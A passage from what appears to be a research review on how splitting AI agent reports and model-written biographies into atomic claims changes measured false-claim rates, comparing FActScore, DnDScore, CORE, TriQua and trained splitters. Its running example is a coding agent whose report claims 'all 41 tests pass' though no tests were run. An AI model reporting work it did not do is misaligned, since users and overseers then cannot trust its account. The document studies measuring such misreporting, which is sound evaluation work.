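Advani also compares a person's labels with a program's on 200 failed tasks. The program used word patterns to classify closing messages as claiming success or admitting failure, and the person's labels matched its answers for 91.5% of the tasks. (The paper gives a kappa of 0.86, but the program's answers were split evenly, so 91.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.) This suggests that it is usually clear whether an agent claims to have finished. However, the sample excluded messages that the program had classified as ambiguous, and the labels covered only this one claim per message.

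### Why the environment is often gone

A transcript usually records an agent's commands and at least part of their output. It rarely includes everything the commands acted on, such as uncommitted files, installed packages, databases and outside services. An annotator checking the login report months later might be able to recover the right version of auth.py but not the database with the account that couldn't log in.

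Annotators can't reliably check a report by rerunning the agent's commands. The commands may install newer packages or fail because a service has changed, and an annotator shouldn't repeat one that sends emails or makes payments. Even if the tests pass on a rerun, they may not have passed when the agent wrote its report.

Websites can also change between an agent's report and the check, so a price that the agent reported correctly on Tuesday may look wrong to someone who checks on Saturday. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to update some of the answers in their benchmark because the correct answers had changed since it was created. Missing records are also a problem in real coding sessions, as shown by the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues couldn't assign to an error type.

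Simulated tasks avoid much of this because the researchers control the environment. In Advani's customer-service tasks, for example, software compared the final state of the database with the state the task required. But this comparison gives only one verdict for the whole task, so researchers would still have to link each claim in the report to a part of the database. Two people could disagree about that link for the same reasons they disagree about how to split the report.

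## Experiments on how splitting changes the share of claims judged false

Suppose the agent in the login example never ran the tests, and everything else in its report is true. If a claim counts as false when the agent had no basis for it, annotator A has one false claim in five ("all 41 tests pass"), or 20%. Annotator B also listed "the test suite was run", so B has two in six, or 33%. Both conclude that the report contains a false claim.

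A and B get different claim-level rates (the share of claims that are false) but the same report-level rate (the share of reports with at least one false claim). Several experiments have measured how much such scores change when the same text is split in different ways. Nearly all the splitters were language models, and the texts were mostly biographies. The results therefore show how different splits affect a score, but not how often people would produce such different splits.

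### Why the two rates behave differently

Take a set of $n$ claims, $f$ of them false, and split one false claim into $k$ smaller ones, of which $j$ are false. The rate changes from $f/n$ to $(f+j-1)/(n+k-1)$, which is an increase exactly when

$$\frac{j-1}{k-1} > \frac{f}{n}.$$

Splitting raises the share of claims judged false if falsehoods are more common among the added claims than in the original set. B splits A's "all 41 tests pass" into three claims, two of them false. This adds two claims, one of them false. Half of the added claims are false, compared with one fifth of A's original claims, so the rate rises to 2/7 (29%). B also combines A's two true claims about auth.py into one, which raises the rate to 2/6 (33%). Splitting a true claim lowers the rate because it adds only true claims.

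The report-level verdict is more stable. If the smaller claims together assert everything the original did, they can't all be true when the original is false, so $j$ is at least 1. Splitting a true claim can produce a false one only if the annotator adds something. So the verdict stays the same under any split that keeps the report's content and adds nothing. The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has roughly this requirement, since every name, number, date, place and qualifier must appear in some fact, with nothing added or dropped.

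Including implied claims can still change the verdict on a report. Suppose the tests never ran but would all have passed, and a claim counts as false only if it is actually untrue. The only false claim is then the implied one, that somebody ran the tests. B includes that claim and A does not, so only B finds a false claim in the report. A report-level figure such as the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues should therefore change little with how finely annotators split the reports, but it can change with which claims they include.

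The argument also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag a fully accurate report 19% of the time when the report is split into four claims and 34% of the time when it is split into eight. Huang saw an effect of this kind, with fact-checking performance falling slightly when a text counted as supported only if all its atomic claims were. Huang attributes the drop to non-essential claims that are hard to verify.

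Report-level rates also treat a report with one wrong number the same as a report with ten invented results, and they penalize agents that write longer reports, which have more chances to contain an error.

### The same biographies under different splitters

Wanner and colleagues showed early on that claim-level scores depend on how the text is split. They took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split them into claims using six methods and a variant of one of them. A language model then checked every claim against Wikipedia to produce a FActScore, which is based on the share of claims that are supported. The average score across the 12 models ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the splitting method.

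Most of that range comes from one method, which builds claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence. It produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia passage is unlikely to state. The other methods all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The finest of them produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest (43.5 per biography against 20.2), but both scored 33.0%.

That tie arises partly because FActScore deducts points from texts with few claims. When Wanner and colleagues recalculated the scores without claims that the source sentence didn't support, the coarsest method scored 37.2% and the finest 35.6%. The recalculation apparently left out the deduction too, since it removed only 0.2 claims per biography from the coarsest method's sets, which could hardly raise that method's score by four points.

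A reasonable change of splitting method may barely move the average score but still change how far apart two systems look, which is usually what people want to know about agents. In the recalculated scores, ChatGPT leads a small model called Alpaca 13B by 20.0 points under the coarsest method and by 15.7 under the finest. The ranking can change too. In the original scores, GPT-4 came first under every method except the grammatical one, where it came third.

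Adding context to a claim can also change its verdict. If someone rewrites the claim "the change fixes the login bug" as "the change to auth.py fixes the login bug" but the agent edited a different file, a checker may reject the claim even though the bug is gone. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DnDScore*, tested combinations of methods for splitting, adding context and checking. In their method, the checker sees the added context but judges only the short claim, so the context helps identify what the claim is about without itself needing support.

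The factuality scores depended on which combination was used. Two claim-level rates may therefore not be comparable even if both teams used "atomic claims", because how each team added context and checked the claims can also change the rates.

### Matching the split to the checker

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) asked whether some claim sizes are easier for a checker to judge. They started with single facts that people had annotated in biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and merged them into texts of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also split the single facts into smaller pieces, some of them trivial, such as "String exists" for a book called *The String*. Three language models checked the texts, each with three kinds of prompt.

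Different checkers were most confident at different text sizes, with confidence measured as the gap between the probabilities a checker gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts and a fine-tuned T5 model about texts containing four. The T5 peak means little, though, because that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across sizes.

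Lu and colleagues then trained a splitter, called dynamic decomposition, that decides whether to divide each claim further and gets a reward when the checker becomes more confident. For texts of two and four facts, it raised the checker's confidence by 0.07 on average compared with four fixed splitting methods. It also raised accuracy by 0.12, but only on the PerplexityAI texts. Accuracy here means correct verdicts on whole texts, and a text counts as true only if all its claims pass.

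They describe the accuracy gains on the ChatGPT texts as negligible. But for texts of two and four facts, their published results imply that accuracy fell by about 0.11 on average, and that the trained splitter was the least accurate of the five methods in five of six settings.

A likely explanation for both results is that the trained splitter led to fewer rejections. That would raise accuracy where most texts are true and lower it where most are false, without making the method any better at telling true texts from false ones. In one setting with four-fact ChatGPT texts, all four fixed methods had an accuracy of exactly 0.835, which is what they would score if 83.5% of the texts were false and the checker rejected at least one claim in every text. The corresponding figure for PerplexityAI, shared by three of the four methods, was 0.392.

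These experiments also show that, when the checker is weak, the accuracy of an all-or-nothing verdict can vary widely with the splitting method. For PerplexityAI texts of two facts, with the same checker and retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.232 with the splitting method of Wanner and colleagues, 0.493 with the FActScore method and 0.753 with the trained splitter.

### Splitters that average 2, 8 and 23 claims

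Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained another splitter, rewarding it for both accurate verdicts and well-formed claims. They compared it with other methods on four collections of biographies and two of general chatbot answers. Their scores measure whether the final verdict on a text was right, not the share of its claims that were false.

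| Splitter | Claims per text | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.75 | 71.37 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.51 | 64.31 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.66 | 65.91 | 64.67 |

Differences between the tests make it hard to conclude from the table that a medium split works best. Dynamic decomposition ran with a different checker, and some of the FActScore prompt's results come from another paper. The splitter with the best scores was trained with feedback from the same checker used to evaluate it. One collection of long BingChat answers also greatly raised the FActScore prompt's average. The prompt produced 72.56 claims per answer on that collection and an average of 13 on the other five, which brought the overall average to 22.92.

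A better comparison is between two prompts given to the same untrained model, with the same checker, on the four biography collections. The FActScore prompt produced 14.0 claims per text and had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts) of 70.4. The VeriScore prompt, which limits the model to verifiable claims, produced 3.8 claims per text and scored 76.4. A text again counted as supported only if every claim was, so more claims meant more chances to reject a text wrongly. But the FActScore prompt also tended to produce repetitive and trivial claims, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", so the six-point difference isn't due only to finer splitting.

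Splitting too little can instead let unsupported answers pass. On the BingChat answers, dynamic decomposition led to the right verdict for 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A checker could make the same mistake with an agent's report if it judged the report as one long claim, found most of it in the log and overlooked the missing test run. With the splitter of Magomere and colleagues, the share of right verdicts was higher for unsupported answers, at 50%, but lower for supported ones, at 61%.

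This failure doesn't show in the F1 scores. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 67.60 for dynamic decomposition on BingChat, higher than the 59.21 for the paper's own splitter. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, and with 8% recall on one of them it can't exceed 56. The published figure must be another kind of F1, perhaps weighted by how common each verdict is. Balanced accuracy for dynamic decomposition on BingChat was 50.9, about the same as guessing.

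### What the remedies cost

Researchers could make claim-level rates less dependent on the split by weighting claims, merging some of them or fixing the granularity by rule. Weighting and merging would have these effects on the login report, again assuming that the tests never ran:

| How the claims count | A's false share | B's false share |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim counts once | 20% | 33% |
| Each sentence has equal weight, divided among its claims | 33% | 22% |
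| Claims that depend on the same evidence count once | 20% | 20% |

If every sentence has equal weight, splitting true sentences differently no longer changes the rate. The sentence about the tests still causes a difference, because A has one false claim there and B has two false claims and one true one, so A's rate is now higher. Weighting by importance might suit users better, but someone would have to assign the weights, and annotators could disagree about those too.

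The nearest test uses weights to select claims, not to calculate the score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) weight each claim by how surprising it is, given obvious facts such as "the subject is a person". Their program then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. To test it, they trained a model to write biographies full of trivial facts. Selection lowered the FActScore of these biographies from 83.0% to 36.2%, of repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%, and of ordinary ones from 54.0% to 49.6%, so padding no longer raised the score.

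This protection depends on the models that judge entailment and surprise, and it also changes the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, the scores of ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. In agent reports, surprising claims also aren't always the important ones. "All tests pass" is among the most predictable things a coding agent can write, so weighting claims by surprise might rank it low, although a user may rely on it more than on anything else in the report.

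B's two false claims are both judged false because the log contains no test run, so merging them into one gives B the same rate as A. But the merged claim no longer separates what the agent did from what resulted, and annotators need a rule for cases where one part is true and the other false. They also have to agree on which evidence each claim depends on, so they can't merge claims until they have looked at the log.

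Published tests have merged claims that repeat or entail each other, a criterion that is easier to define than shared evidence. *DnDScore* applied the selection method of Jiang and colleagues to its claim sets, which left an average of between 19 and 25 claims per biography, whichever method had produced them. Scores mostly changed by less than two points, but they fell by almost four when a model had added context before splitting, because this produced many near-duplicates. So merging can make claim counts much more uniform without changing the score much, at least for biographies without deliberate padding.

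*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a fixed rule that counts relations instead of sentences. Its system writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as a date or place as qualifiers. The core fact and each qualifier count as one unit each, and repeated units count once. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" is therefore three units, and a wrong year makes one of them false instead of the whole claim.

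Under the rule, some disagreements don't change the count. In "Alberto Malesani managed Italian club Genoa", an annotator could attach "Italian club" as a qualifier or list it as a separate fact, and it counts as one unit either way. But the rule doesn't determine whether "the test suite was run" belongs in the list.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, scores under this rule differed from human scores by 0.082 on average with the main model. The difference was 0.092 when each fact and its qualifiers counted as one claim, and 0.085 when repeated units stayed in. Scoring by unit also came closer to the human scores with all four other models, though always by less than two percentage points. The human scores are shares of supported atomic facts, so part of the gain may come from using units about the same size as the human annotators' units.

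Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checking every component can be too strict. On a collection of short claims with evidence supplied, not splitting gave the best overall results. With the main model, F1 was 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with their method, and with a smaller model the gap was four points. If Lu and colleagues are right that checkers differ in the claim size they handle best, a fixed rule may also suit some checkers better than others.

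Researchers could also show the disagreement by publishing results under both a coarse and a fine split. For the login report, they would give the false share as 20% to 33% and add that both splits contain a false claim. A comparison between two agents is fairly safe if the same agent has the lower false share under both splits, but readers shouldn't trust it if the order changes.

Work by Wanner and colleagues comes close to testing whether publishing scores from two splits shows how robust a result is, and it suggests that the splits have to differ substantially. Two of their prompts, which had different instructions but the same worked examples, produced average scores of 34.9% and 35.3%. Publishing both scores would have made the result look more robust than it was.

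The main expense is checking the claims a second time. Wanner and colleagues used 450 GPU hours to score the biographies under all their splits, or about 64 hours per split for 6,000 texts. Many teams can afford that, but having people split and check every agent report twice would be much more expensive, so teams would probably do it only for a sample.
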